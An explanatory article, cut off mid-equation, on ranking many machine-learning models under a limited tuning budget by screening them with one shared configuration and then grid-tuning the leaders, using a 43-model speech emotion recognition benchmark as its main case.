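# Comparing many trained models on a limited tuning budget: screening with one shared configuration, then tuning the leaders

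## Why not every model can be fully tuned

A two-phase comparison ranks many machine-learning models when there isn't enough computing time to find good training settings for each one. In the screening phase, researchers train every model once, all with the same settings. In the tuning phase, they retrain each of the top-scoring models many times with different settings and report its best score. This saves a lot of computation, but it works only to the extent that the models that do well with shared settings are also the ones that would do well with their own.

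The order of the models usually matters more than their exact scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because models on the classic image benchmarks kept their order from one dataset to the next but not their absolute scores. If that is right, a protocol does little harm when it lowers every model's score by the same few points. It can rank the wrong model first, though, if it lowers some scores more than others.

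### Training, configurations and grids

A model here means an architecture together with its starting weights. The architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns an input into a prediction, and the weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights using small batches of labelled examples. For each batch, the computer makes predictions, measures the error with a loss function, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower that error (the gradient), and moves every weight a little. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

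A hyperparameter is a setting that someone has to choose before this starts. Three of them matter most for what follows:

- The batch size is the number of examples behind each update of the weights.
- The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each update. If it is too high, training overshoots and may never settle. If it is too low, training ends while the weights are still far from a good solution.
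- The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in its plain form, subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give every weight its own step size.

Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) recommends Adam and SGD with momentum as well-established optimisers, but warns that no optimiser is best for every kind of problem and architecture.

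A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, such as Adam with a learning rate of .0001 and a batch size of 4. A run is one training of one model under one configuration. The simplest way to look for a good configuration is grid search, which takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and does a run for every combination. The set of combinations is the search space. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the factorial designs that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in the 1930s. The weakness of grid search, which the survey also points out, is that the number of runs is the product of the lengths of the lists, so it grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters.

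The standard way to pick a winner after the search is to split the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between runs, and a test set for computing the reported score. Training scores are no use for choosing the winner, because a large network can come close to memorising the training data. Test scores are also unsuitable, because the highest of many scores on the same examples is partly due to luck. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) formally states the rule, which is to select the configuration with the highest validation accuracy and report its test accuracy.

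### Best at one configuration, or best when tuned

Let f(m, c) be the score of model m on held-out data after training with configuration c. Franceschi and colleagues use nearly the same notation for a single learning algorithm and call f the response function. There is no known formula for f, so finding each value requires training a model. The values are also random, because the order of the training examples and any randomly chosen starting weights differ between runs, but for simplicity we treat each value as fixed for now.

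With f in hand, "which model is best?" turns out to be two questions. One asks which model has the highest f(m, c) at a single configuration c that all models share. The other asks which model has the highest score when each may use its own best configuration, that is, the highest value of max f(m, c) over all c in the search space. Two invented models and two learning rates are enough to make the answers differ:

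| | Learning rate .0001 | Learning rate .001 | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .68 | .64 | .68 |
| Model B | .61 | .72 | .72 |

Model A is better by .07 when both models are trained at .0001, but B is better by .04 when both are tuned. Neither result is a mistake, but the result at a shared configuration depends on which configuration is chosen (at .001, B wins easily), while comparing the tuned models gives one result for the whole search space.

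A model's tuning gain is its score after tuning minus its score under the shared configuration. With .0001 as the shared learning rate, A gains nothing and B gains .11. B overtakes A exactly when its gain exceeds A's by more than A's original lead, and here .11 is larger than .07. If every model gained .11, A would still be ahead, so a large gain from tuning does not in itself threaten a ranking. The ranking is at risk when gains differ between models, and a comparison at one shared configuration gives no information about those differences.

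Large gains from tuning are easy to find. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for testing models that predict how a physical system evolves, and its creators published baseline scores from a largely shared configuration with little or no tuning. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tuned one of these models, the Tucker-factorised Fourier neural operator, by trying tens of configurations on each dataset under the same limit of 12 hours per run. Its error fell below that of both published neural-operator baselines on 15 of 17 tasks, even though it received only one past state of the system and the originals received up to four. On one fluid-mixing task, the tuned model had an error of 0.13, while all the published baselines had errors above 10, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives 1. On several of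 the astrophysical tasks, tuning hardly changed the result.

This is good evidence that an architecture's score at one configuration can be a poor guide to how well it can perform after tuning, and that the size of the shortfall is hard to guess in advance. It does not show that tuning reverses the ranking, because Pincha and colleagues tuned only one model family. They decline to conclude which architecture is better, since the convolutional networks in the same table might improve just as much.

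A survey by Franceschi and colleagues describes a 2015 study by Yogatama and colleagues on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The study tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and reached 91.56% accuracy. A convolutional network that ignored word order reached 91.58%, and the best network, which took word order into account, reached 92.22%. Tuning had brought a very simple model nearly level with the state of the art of the time. The survey concludes that hyperparameters may decide what counts as the state of the art.

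### Forty-three models of emotional speech

*INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues, 2024) examines how far speech emotion recognition, the task of telling a speaker's emotional state from a recording, has come since the field's first public competition in 2009. It compares 43 audio models from the 15 years in between. Fourteen are small networks that read hand-designed acoustic features. Another fourteen come from image recognition and treat the spectrogram of a recording as a picture. Two work directly on the raw sound wave. The remaining thirteen had already been trained on large audio collections, six with labels and seven mainly without. There is no obvious reason why one learning rate should suit models this different.

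The data come from the original competition. FAU-AIBO contains 18,216 short stretches of speech by German children talking to the robot dog Aibo, which a hidden operator controlled. The training set and the two speakers in the validation set come from one school, and the test set comes from another. The same recordings are used for a two-class task, which separates negative from non-negative speech, and a five-class task, with the labels anger, emphatic, neutral, motherese (which also covers joyful speech) and a class for the rest. A follow-up, *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025), added a third task on MSP-Podcast, a much larger set of podcast clips, with the classes anger, happiness, neutral and sadness.

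All three tasks are scored by unweighted average recall (UAR). Recall is the share of a class that the model recognises correctly, and UAR averages the recalls with equal weight for each class, however rare. This matters because most of the children's speech is neutral. If a test set had 800 non-negative and 200 negative recordings, a model that always answered "non-negative" would be right 80% of the time, but its recalls would be 1 and 0, so its UAR would be .50. Guessing therefore scores .50 with two classes, .25 with four and .20 with five.

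In the screening phase, which the studies call the exploration phase, all 43 models were trained with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of .0001 and a batch size of 4. In the tuning phase, five leading models went through a grid search. On the two-class task, a convolutional network called CNN14 led after screening, but a version of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 led after tuning.

### Counting the runs

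The grid for FAU-AIBO had two optimisers (Adam and SGD), three learning rates (.01, .001 and .0001) and three batch sizes (4, 8 and 16), which makes 18 configurations. Running every configuration on all 43 models would have taken 774 runs for each task. The two-phase protocol took 43 runs for screening and 5 × 18 = 90 for tuning, 133 in total. The MSP-Podcast grid left out batch size, so it had only six configurations.

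| Task | Full grid for all 43 models | Screening + tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO, two classes | 774 | 43 + 90 = 133 |
| FAU-AIBO, five classes | 774 | 43 + 90 = 133 |
| MSP-Podcast, four classes | 258 | 43 + 30 = 73 |
| All three | 1,806 | 339 |

How much time this saves depends on the length of a run. Franceschi and colleagues mention that training ResNet-50, an image network also among the 43, on a standard set of small images takes more than two hours on one rented cloud machine. If every run took two hours, 774 runs would occupy such a machine for about 64 days, and 133 runs for about 11. Even at about 13 minutes each, the 36,000 mostly modest networks that Fregonara and colleagues trained took roughly 8,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

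The saving is very unevenly spread. On each FAU-AIBO task, 90 of the 133 runs, about two thirds, were tuning runs for the five leaders. Each leader had 19 runs in all and each of the other 38 models had one. Counting runs even understates the imbalance, because a screening run lasted 30 epochs and a tuning run 50. By epochs, the tuning phase took 4,500 out of 5,790, which is more than three quarters. (On MSP-Podcast it was the other way round: for lack of time, a tuning run there lasted only 5 epochs.)

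A well-equipped laboratory could probably complete 774 runs for models of this size, but 18 configurations is a small grid. Adding one hyperparameter with three values would raise the count to 2,322 runs per task, and repeating every run three times to average out chance would raise it to 6,966. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point to an earlier study of the same recordings that optimised 15 hyperparameters. A full grid with only two values for each would have 32,768 configurations for a single model. A model can only be "fully tuned" within a chosen search space, and researchers with larger budgets tend to choose larger spaces.

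### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of the tuning playbook, sorts hyperparameters by their role in a given experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are of no interest in themselves, but the experimenter has to tune them separately for each value of the scientific ones to make a fair comparison. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout. A hyperparameter's role can change from one experiment to the next. In an experiment on whether deeper networks do better, the number of layers is a scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture.

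Fixing a hyperparameter is legitimate, but Google says that fixed hyperparameters "create caveats for any conclusions you draw from the experiments", since the result may not hold at other values. This risk is greatest for settings that interact strongly with whatever is being compared. Google puts the learning rate and the optimiser's other internal settings in this group, and says to generally assume that they need separate tuning.

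In the speech benchmark, the scientific variable is the model. Screening fixes the optimiser, learning rate and batch size, so the claim that CNN14 came first on the two-class task must be limited to training with Adam, a learning rate of .0001 and a batch size of 4. Tuning treats these three settings as nuisance hyperparameters, so that qualification is no longer needed. Other qualifications still apply, because both phases use the same loss function and cut or pad the training recordings to three seconds, and within each phase every model trains for the same number of epochs.

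Of the three hyperparameters, the learning rate has the strongest case for tuning by the standards of Google's playbook. The playbook typically treats the optimiser as either a scientific or a fixed hyperparameter. It advises against tuning batch size to improve the validation score, because any batch size should reach the same final performance if the optimiser's settings and the regularisation (the measures against overfitting) are well tuned and training is long enough. Those conditions are demanding, and the benchmark probably did not meet them. It held the number of epochs at 50, so a batch size of 16 gave a model only a quarter as many updates as a batch size of 4, and changing the batch size also changed the amount of training.

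Tuning more hyperparameters is not always better. Google warns that the more nuisance hyperparameters one tunes on a limited budget, the greater the risk of tuning each too thinly and reaching a wrong conclusion. It advises fixing a setting when the resulting caveat is less of a burden than tuning would be. A two-phase comparison tunes the optimiser, learning rate and batch size for the five leaders, which removes the caveat about those settings. The caveat remains for the other 38 models, each of which has only a single score, obtained with Adam, a learning rate of .0001 and a batch size of 4.

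## The screening phase: one shared configuration for every model

On each task, 38 of the 43 speech models were trained only once, so the ranking includes any effect the shared configuration had on their scores. Researchers have to choose that configuration, how long to train every model, and which epoch of each run to use for the test score.

### What the models share

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained all 43 models for 30 epochs with Adam, a learning rate of .0001 and a batch size of 4. (A table caption in their 2024 paper gives the learning rate as .01, but the paper's text and the 2025 follow-up give .0001.) They chose a batch size of 4 because every model fitted on their lower-end graphics cards at that size, and they had less access to the larger cards that could have held all the models at a higher one. Under a shared configuration, the model that needs the most memory limits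 the batch size for all the others, even small networks that would fit easily with 64 examples at a time.

The models also shared a loss function, weighted cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct class. The weighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor that is larger for rarer classes, so that the many neutral recordings do not dominate the total loss. One difference was that the researchers froze the first layers, which turn raw sound into features, in most of the speech models that had learned mainly from unlabelled audio. In the other models, every weight could change.

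Training length is harder to equalise, because an update takes far more computation in a large transformer than in a small network that reads hand-designed features. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates, regardless of computing time. MSP-Podcast has 44,586 training clips, so at a batch size of 4 an epoch takes about 11,100 updates and 30 epochs take about 334,000. A limit on computing time, like the 12 hours per run that Pincha and colleagues allowed for physics simulations, would have given the small models many more updates than the large ones. Equal updates are better for finding which model learns most from the same amount of training, and equal time for finding which does best on the same hardware in the same time. Under either rule, some models may not have finished learning when training stops.

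After each epoch, the researchers measured the model on the validation set, and they computed the test score with the weights from the best epoch. This reduces the harm from training too long for models that overfit early. If a model peaks at epoch 6 and then gets worse, its score comes from epoch 6. Choosing the best epoch doesn't help a model that learns slowly in the same way, since its best epoch may come after the thirtieth.

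### The screening scores

The table shows 13 of the 43 models, among them the leader on each task.

| Model | Two classes | Five classes | MSP-Podcast, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | .692 | .394 | .524 |
| LSTM on 2010 features | .689 | .406 | .486 |
| ResNet50 | .688 | .428 | .510 |
| HuBERT large | .667 | .418 | .570 |
| w2v2-L-12-avd | .684 | .411 | .609 |
| Whisper-tiny | .684 | .380 | .387 |
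| Whisper-base | .686 | .200 | .250 |
| Whisper-small | .656 | .279 | .405 |
| ConvNeXt-small | .674 | .406 | .531 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | .500 | .400 | .518 |
| MLP on 2013 features | .498 | .201 | .503 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | .500 | .200 | .250 |
| HuBERT base | .500 | .200 | .250 |
| *Guessing* | .500 | .200 | .250 |

CNN14 had already learned to label general sounds, and ResNet50 and ConvNeXt come from image recognition. Whisper is a family of speech recognisers, used here in its three smallest sizes, which are tiny, base and small in ascending order. The LSTM is a small recurrent network that takes acoustic features that change during a recording. The MLP is an even simpler network that takes one set of summary features for the whole recording.

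CNN14 led the two-class task by only .003, and seven other models were within .01 of it. ResNet50 led the five-class task by .010. The largest lead was on MSP-Podcast, where w2v2-L-12-avd, a shortened wav2vec 2.0 model, scored .609 and HuBERT large came second with .570. But w2v2-L-12-avd had already been trained on an earlier release of MSP-Podcast to rate emotions on continuous scales. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of its lead. A shared configuration doesn't remove this kind of advantage, which comes from the starting weights.

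### Scores at chance level

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count a model as better than chance only if its UAR is more than .01 above guessing. By that standard, 10 of the 43 models failed on the two-class task, 12 on the five-class task and 10 on MSP-Podcast, for a total of 32 of the 129 screening runs, or about a quarter. Sixteen models failed at least once, and five failed on all three tasks: the image networks AlexNet and VGG19, the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, and HuBERT base.

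A model can score at chance on one task and still be able to recognise emotion. Whisper-base came fourth of 43 on the two-class task with .686, but scored .200, which is chance, on the five-class task, which uses the same recordings with different labels. The smaller and larger Whisper models both beat chance on every task. ConvNeXt-tiny showed the opposite pattern, scoring at chance (.500) on two classes and .400 on five. Four of the small MLPs were at chance on both sets of labels for the children's speech, but scored about .50 on MSP-Podcast, where chance is .25.

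A model gets scores of exactly .500, .200 and .250 by giving every recording the same label. A merely weak model would usually get some recordings of several classes right and score a little above chance.

The training loss can help separate the cases. A model that assigns equal probability to each of K classes has a cross-entropy of ln K, which is 0.69 for two classes, 1.39 for four and 1.61 for five. If the loss stays near that value throughout training, the model has learned nothing even about its training examples, and the optimisation has failed. If the training loss falls steadily while the validation score stays at chance, the problem is instead that the model is memorising its training data.

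Google advises checking what fraction of runs diverge or give very bad results before interpreting an experiment. If the fraction is large, the search space needs to change, and sometimes the cause is a bug in the training code. In screening, it would be sensible to repeat the failed runs with a lower learning rate before dropping those models. On the two-class task, this would have added ten runs, raising the total for both phases from 133 to 143.

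Leaving failed runs in the results also affects the conclusions drawn about the models. The rank correlation between scores on the two-class and five-class tasks, which used the same recordings, was .58. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that different tasks suit different models, but part of the disagreement must come from runs like those of Whisper-base, which ranked near the top on one task and at the bottom on the other. Screening scores also had almost no correlation with the models' year of publication. Three of the five models that failed on every task are speech transformers from 2020 and 2021, so failed training probably made the newer models look worse as a group.

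### Why one learning rate does not suit every network

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2024) say the failures most likely came from hyperparameters that "favour some models more than others".

One is depth. If each layer simply multiplies its input by a single weight, an update that raises every weight by 1% increases the output by 3% in a three-layer network and by 22% in a twenty-layer one. Real networks are more complicated, but changes still compound from layer to layer, so a step that is safe in a shallow network may be too large in a deep one.

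Normalisation layers counteract this by rescaling the numbers that pass through them to a standard mean and spread. In the chain of twenty, rescaling after each multiplication would cancel the growth. Residual connections also help by adding a layer's input to its output, so each layer only has to learn a correction.

The image networks in the benchmark offer a rough check, since they all started from weights trained on photographs and took the same kind of spectrogram as input. AlexNet and the four VGG networks have no normalisation layers, and 8 of their 15 screening runs ended at chance. ResNet50, EfficientNet and the four ConvNeXt networks have them, and only 1 of their 18 runs ended at chance. The effect of depth was less clear. VGG19, the deepest VGG, failed on every task, but VGG16 never failed, and the shallower VGG11 and VGG13 failed once each. The three Swin transformers also have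 normalisation layers, but three of their nine runs ended at chance and four more ended within .05 of it.

Pretrained models also limit the learning rate, because large updates can destroy the useful weights they start with. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports from preliminary experiments that updating more of a pretrained model's parameters generally requires a smaller learning rate. The right rate also varies with the kind of model. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) chooses among rates of .00001 to .00003 for language models and .0001 to .0005 for image models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned text models for comparison at .00001, a tenth of the rate they used for audio models.

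The last reason is gradient noise. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it is about 2.8 times as large with 4 examples as with 32. Small batches may also miss whole classes. If 80% of recordings are non-negative, 41% of batches of 4 contain no negative recording, compared with fewer than 0.1% of batches of 32. Many updates then push the model towards predicting the same class for every recording. With a low learning rate, these updates largely average out before the weights have moved far, but with a high one they may move a sensitive model's weights to a point from which it cannot recover.

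### The speech transformers that failed

The failures of wav2vec 2.0 base and large and HuBERT base are the most surprising, because all three are widely used speech models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared each network's internal representations before and after fine-tuning. The early layers of these three had changed more than those of the speech transformers that trained successfully, and the researchers suspect that the learning rate was too high. (EfficientNet also changed a lot and still scored .537 on MSP-Podcast, so a large change is not always harmful.)

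An earlier study by some of the same people complicates this explanation. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos et al., 2022) fine-tuned the same three models on an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, also using Adam with a learning rate of .0001, and all three trained well. It had the models predict continuous ratings, including arousal (how activated the speaker sounds) and valence (how positive), and scored them with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human ratings and around 0 for none.

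| Model | Arousal, 2022 | Valence, 2022 | Screening UAR on MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | .658 | .248 | .524 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | .717 | .482 | .250 |
| HuBERT base | .711 | .532 | .250 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | .725 | .421 | .250 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | .745 | .635 | .555 |

In 2022 all three models beat CNN14, and on arousal they came within .035 of the study's best model. In the later benchmark they were far behind CNN14. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 CNN14 started from random weights and had its own training recipe, while the later one was pretrained. Still, the 2022 results make it hard to believe that .250 reflects what the three transformers can do.

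A learning rate of .0001 is evidently not too high for these models in general, but it may be too high with a batch size of 4. Wagner and colleagues used batches of 32. One common rule of thumb is to change the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Another, often used with Adam, is to change it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. For a drop from 32 to 4, the first rule would lower .0001 to about .000013, and the second to about .000035.

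Training length also differed. Wagner and colleagues trained for 5 epochs on 62 hours of speech, which is roughly 6,000 updates if the training clips were about as long as the test clips. In the later benchmark, a model went through nearly twice that many updates in its first epoch, before the first chance to save its weights. The loss function and the labels differed too, so the batch size is a plausible but unproven explanation. Rerunning the three models with only the batch size changed would test it.

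Model size does not explain the failure. Wagner and colleagues describe both the large wav2vec 2.0 model that failed and a multilingual version that scored .561 as having 24 transformer layers and 317 million parameters. The failed model was trained on English audiobooks, while the multilingual one was trained on parliamentary speech in 23 languages. Either that difference or some detail of the released networks, such as the position of the normalisation layers, made the failed model much more sensitive to the shared configuration.

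### Recipes that favour an architecture

Failed runs are easy to spot, but a configuration can also lower a model's score by a few points without any obvious sign. In an example from image recognition, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (*ResNet strikes back*, 2021) developed one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and trained each network with both. Both recipes ran for 300 epochs with the same batch size. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard photo collection.

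| | Recipe developed for ResNet-50 | Recipe developed for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S when both are trained with the ResNet-50 recipe, but not when both are trained with the DeiT-S recipe. When each model uses the recipe developed for it, DeiT-S leads by half a point, so screening with the ResNet-50 recipe would have put the wrong model first. The reversal is small, since ResNet-50 leads by only 0.3 points with its own recipe and its repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. On a second test set, DeiT-S was slightly ahead with both recipes.

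The same paper contains a larger reversal. In earlier published results, ResNet-50 scored 76.1% and EfficientNet-B1 scored 79.1%. When Wightman and colleagues trained both with their longest ResNet-50 recipe, ResNet-50 reached 80.4% and EfficientNet-B1 only 79.2%.

The choice of which layers to train is also part of the configuration, and it can change the ranking. When Wagner and colleagues froze the transformer layers of their speech models, the multilingual model XLS-R scored .325 on valence and wav2vec 2.0 base scored .300, as calculated from the differences they report. With those layers trainable, wav2vec 2.0 base rose to .482 and XLS-R only to .359. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect in vision models that guide robot control. Fine-tuning improved every model tested over its frozen version, but by very different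 amounts, and the ranking tended to change.

More recent work on language-model architectures shows how a shared recipe can lead to a mistaken claim about what an architecture can do. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) studied a task in which a network reads a sequence of paired symbols and must then give the partners of several symbols it has seen. Earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent networks can do this only if their internal state is about as large as the sequence is long. Transformers had no such difficulty. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the comparison with a much finer grid of learning rates, in a study of more than 3,000 runs.

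The transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates. Two of the newer architectures, Mamba and Hyena, scored near zero at most rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range that the earlier grid could miss. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its internal state. Hyena improved but remained well behind transformers at small sizes, so the learning rate explained only part of the gap. The task is artificial and the networks are small, but Okpekpe and Orvieto averaged over three runs, and their explanation for the earlier result is convincing.

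Their finding also suggests that a high screening score is partly a sign of tolerance to different learning rates. An architecture that tolerates many learning rates will do well under almost any shared configuration, while one with a narrow window will do well only if the shared learning rate falls inside it. Knowing how tolerant a model is helps anyone who can do little tuning, but tolerance is different from the best score a model can reach.

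How far good settings carry over from one architecture to another seems to vary. Mateen, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures*, trained 30 image architectures with the same optimiser, batch size and initial learning rate. They varied one regularisation setting and the schedule, which is the rule for changing the learning rate during training. For the 20 architectures whose results they could identify individually, the best runs were spread over all ten families of schedule, and no family was best for more than three architectures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each "best schedule" comes from the single highest-scoring run, all training stopped after five epochs, and the best scores of the ten families were only about two points apart. With differences that small, chance alone would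 scatter the winners widely.

*Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) measures this more directly. Across all 190 pairs of 20 image architectures, the average rank correlation between the effects of recipe changes was .46, where 1 would mean that the recipes ranked in the same order on every architecture. The correlation fell to .19 after the researchers removed the part associated with the effective learning rate. So a recipe that works well for one architecture is more likely than not to be a decent choice for another, mainly because both respond to the overall size of the updates, but many exceptions are possible.

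### Alternatives to a single configuration

Researchers who want to keep screening cheap can relax the shared configuration in several ways, each of which holds something different equal.

| Screening method | Equal for all models | Free to differ | Runs for 43 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared configuration | Hyperparameter values and number of epochs | How well the values suit each model | 43 |
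| Published defaults | Number of runs | Values, training length and the effort behind the defaults | 43 |
| Rule based on architecture | The rule | The values it gives, and how well it applies | 43, plus any runs to calibrate the rule |
| Better of two shared configurations | The two options and the number of attempts | Which option each model uses | 86 |

Using each model's published defaults avoids the most obvious mismatches. Wagner and colleagues did this in part, training CNN14 with SGD, a learning rate of .01 and batches of 64 for 60 epochs, a recipe quite unlike the one they used for the transformers. But differences in score may then come from the recipes. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives each network its standard learning rate and states that its comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of architecture. Defaults also vary in quality.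 ResNet-50's 2021 score is 4.3 points higher than its old one, and much of that gain comes from six more years of progress in training methods, so comparing models by their defaults tends to penalise old ones. A default developed for one dataset also may not suit another.

Instead of using published values, a rule can calculate the learning rate from the network's structure. *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters* (2024) derives a rule for MLPs and convolutional networks that sets the learning rate and the size of the random starting weights from the depth, the pattern of connections and the size of the convolution filters. Adjusting these two settings for each network was enough to overturn rankings in existing benchmarks of architecture design. But the rule would leave many cases open in a collection like the 43 speech models. The paper lists as limitations the effect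 of width on the learning rate and the effect of depth in networks with normalisation layers. Its rule for starting weights also doesn't apply to pretrained models, which already have their weights.

If there is only enough computation for one configuration, it makes sense to choose the one that does least harm to the models it suits badly. *Which and When to Admit* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method on three language models with learning rates of .0002 and .00002. Qwen3-8B did better with the higher rate, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better with the lower one. Using the higher rate for all three would have lowered Gemma's score by 1.36 percentage points, while using the lower one would have lowered Qwen's by only 0.21. A pilot test on a few very different models could reveal such an imbalance before the full screening. Intuition is less dependable than a pilot test. *ArchitectureIQ*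 (2026) asked language models to predict which of several training set-ups would do best. They were right 81–95% of the time when the same set-up won on two datasets, but only about half the time when changing just the dataset changed the winner.

Trying two configurations on each model and keeping the better validation score removes much of the need to guess. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* uses a short version with four learning rates. For each language model and dataset, it trains with each rate for one epoch, twice, on 90% of the training data and compares the results on the remaining 10%. Such a trial can miss the best rate for longer training, but it should catch most complete failures. With more options, this becomes a small search for every model, which divides the budget differently. The options also need to be far enough apart. For the 43 speech models, learning rates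 of .0001 and .00001 would have covered both the value chosen for the audio models and the one chosen for text. The second rate would have added 43 runs per task, fewer than half the 90 used to tune the five leaders on each set of labels for the children's speech.

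## The tuning phase: grid search on the leading models

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tuned the same five models on both sets of labels for the children's speech, trying Adam and SGD with learning rates of .01, .001 and .0001 and batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. On MSP-Podcast they tuned a different five, varying only the optimiser and the learning rate. A table caption in the 2025 paper also lists batch size for MSP-Podcast, but the method description does not. The grid includes the shared configuration from screening.

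### The tuned scores

| Task and model | Screening | Best in the grid | 95% interval | Tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two classes** | | | | |
| w2v2-L-12-avd | .684 | .717 | .706–.728 | +.033 |
| Whisper-tiny | .684 | .707 | .696–.718 | +.023 |
| ResNet50 | .688 | .690 | .680–.701 | +.002 |
| LSTM on 2010 features | .689 | .685 | .674–.696 | −.004 |
| CNN14 | .692 | .672 | .661–.683 | −.020 |
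| **Five classes** | | | | |
| Whisper-tiny | .380 | .454 | .437–.472 | +.074 |
| w2v2-L-12-avd | .411 | .448 | .431–.465 | +.037 |
| CNN14 | .394 | .448 | .428–.467 | +.054 |
| ResNet50 | .428 | .423 | .405–.441 | −.005 |
| LSTM on 2010 features | .406 | .394 | .377–.411 | −.012 |
| **MSP-Podcast, four classes** | | | | |
| w2v2-L-12-avd | .609 | .650 | .642–.658 | +.041 |
| HuBERT large | .570 | .624 | .615–.633 | +.054 |
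| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" version | .555 | .563 | .554–.571 | +.008 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, multilingual version | .561 | .554 | .546–.562 | −.007 |
| EfficientNet | .537 | .531 | .523–.540 | −.006 |

Gains from tuning averaged only .018 but ranged from −.020 to +.074. Seven of the fifteen gains exceeded .02, six of them for transformers pretrained on speech. Tuning changed the top model for both children's speech tasks but not for MSP-Podcast.

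The intervals come from bootstrapping, which scores the trained model on many new test sets drawn at random from the original recordings, with repeats allowed. They show how much a score depends on which recordings are in the test set. By this measure, the lead of w2v2-L-12-avd on MSP-Podcast looks solid, since its whole interval lies above HuBERT large's, while the top three on five classes are too close to separate. The intervals don't measure how much the score would change if someone trained the same model again. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers kept the configuration that did best on the test set.

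Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues saw "very high variability" between configurations within each model's grid. They conclude that screening with another shared configuration could have ranked the models differently, and they recommend trying at least a few configurations for every model and reporting the range of results. The best run on MSP-Podcast supports their concern, because it used SGD instead of the shared configuration's optimiser and its learning rate of .01 differed from the shared one by a factor of 100.

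### How CNN14 lost ground in a search that included its old settings

After the grid search, CNN14's score on two classes fell from .692 to .672, and five of the other fourteen results also fell. If every configuration had one fixed score, no result could have fallen, because the 18 configurations searched included the shared one.

The highest test score among CNN14's 18 tuning runs was .672, so its new run with the shared configuration scored at most .672. The same three hyperparameter values therefore gave two scores at least .020 apart.

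One difference between those runs is their length, 30 epochs in screening and 50 in tuning. Longer training gives more epochs to choose from, but the researchers chose the best one using a validation set of only two children. A later epoch can fit those two voices slightly better and the children from the other school slightly worse, which raises the validation score and lowers the test score.

Chance is another possible explanation. Google says identical settings can give different results because of the order of the examples, the starting weights, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and even the order of parallel arithmetic. It warns that this variation alone can produce statistically significant differences between two trained models. This may have happened with CNN14, whose screening score of .692 is well outside its tuned interval of .661 to .683.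 A model that ranks first out of 43 has probably also had some luck, so it would tend to score lower if the run were repeated.

It helps to split the tuning gain into two parts:

tuning gain = (best score in the grid − score of the shared configuration when rerun in the grid) + (score of that rerun − screening score)

The first bracket contains the effect of the hyperparameters, plus some luck from taking the highest of many scores. It cannot be negative if the best run is chosen using the same test scores. The second contains only the effects of training length and chance, and for CNN14 on two classes it must be −.020 or lower. The gains are ambiguous too, since some of Whisper-tiny's .074 may come from training for 20 more epochs. On MSP-Podcast, the tuning runs were one-sixth as long as the screening runs, so the small declines for EfficientNet and the multilingual model may come from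 stopping early.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tabulate only the best score of each grid, so the two brackets can't be separated. They could also have reported the rerun on the children's speech without extra computation, since that run was already part of the grid. Repeating it three more times for each of the five models would have added 15 runs per task and given a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance.

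### Why Adam and SGD need different learning rates

The grid offered both optimisers the same three learning rates. That looks even-handed, but a learning rate means something different in each. For a weight with gradient g and a learning rate η, plain SGD changes the weight by

−η × g

and Adam changes it by

−η × m / (√v + ε),

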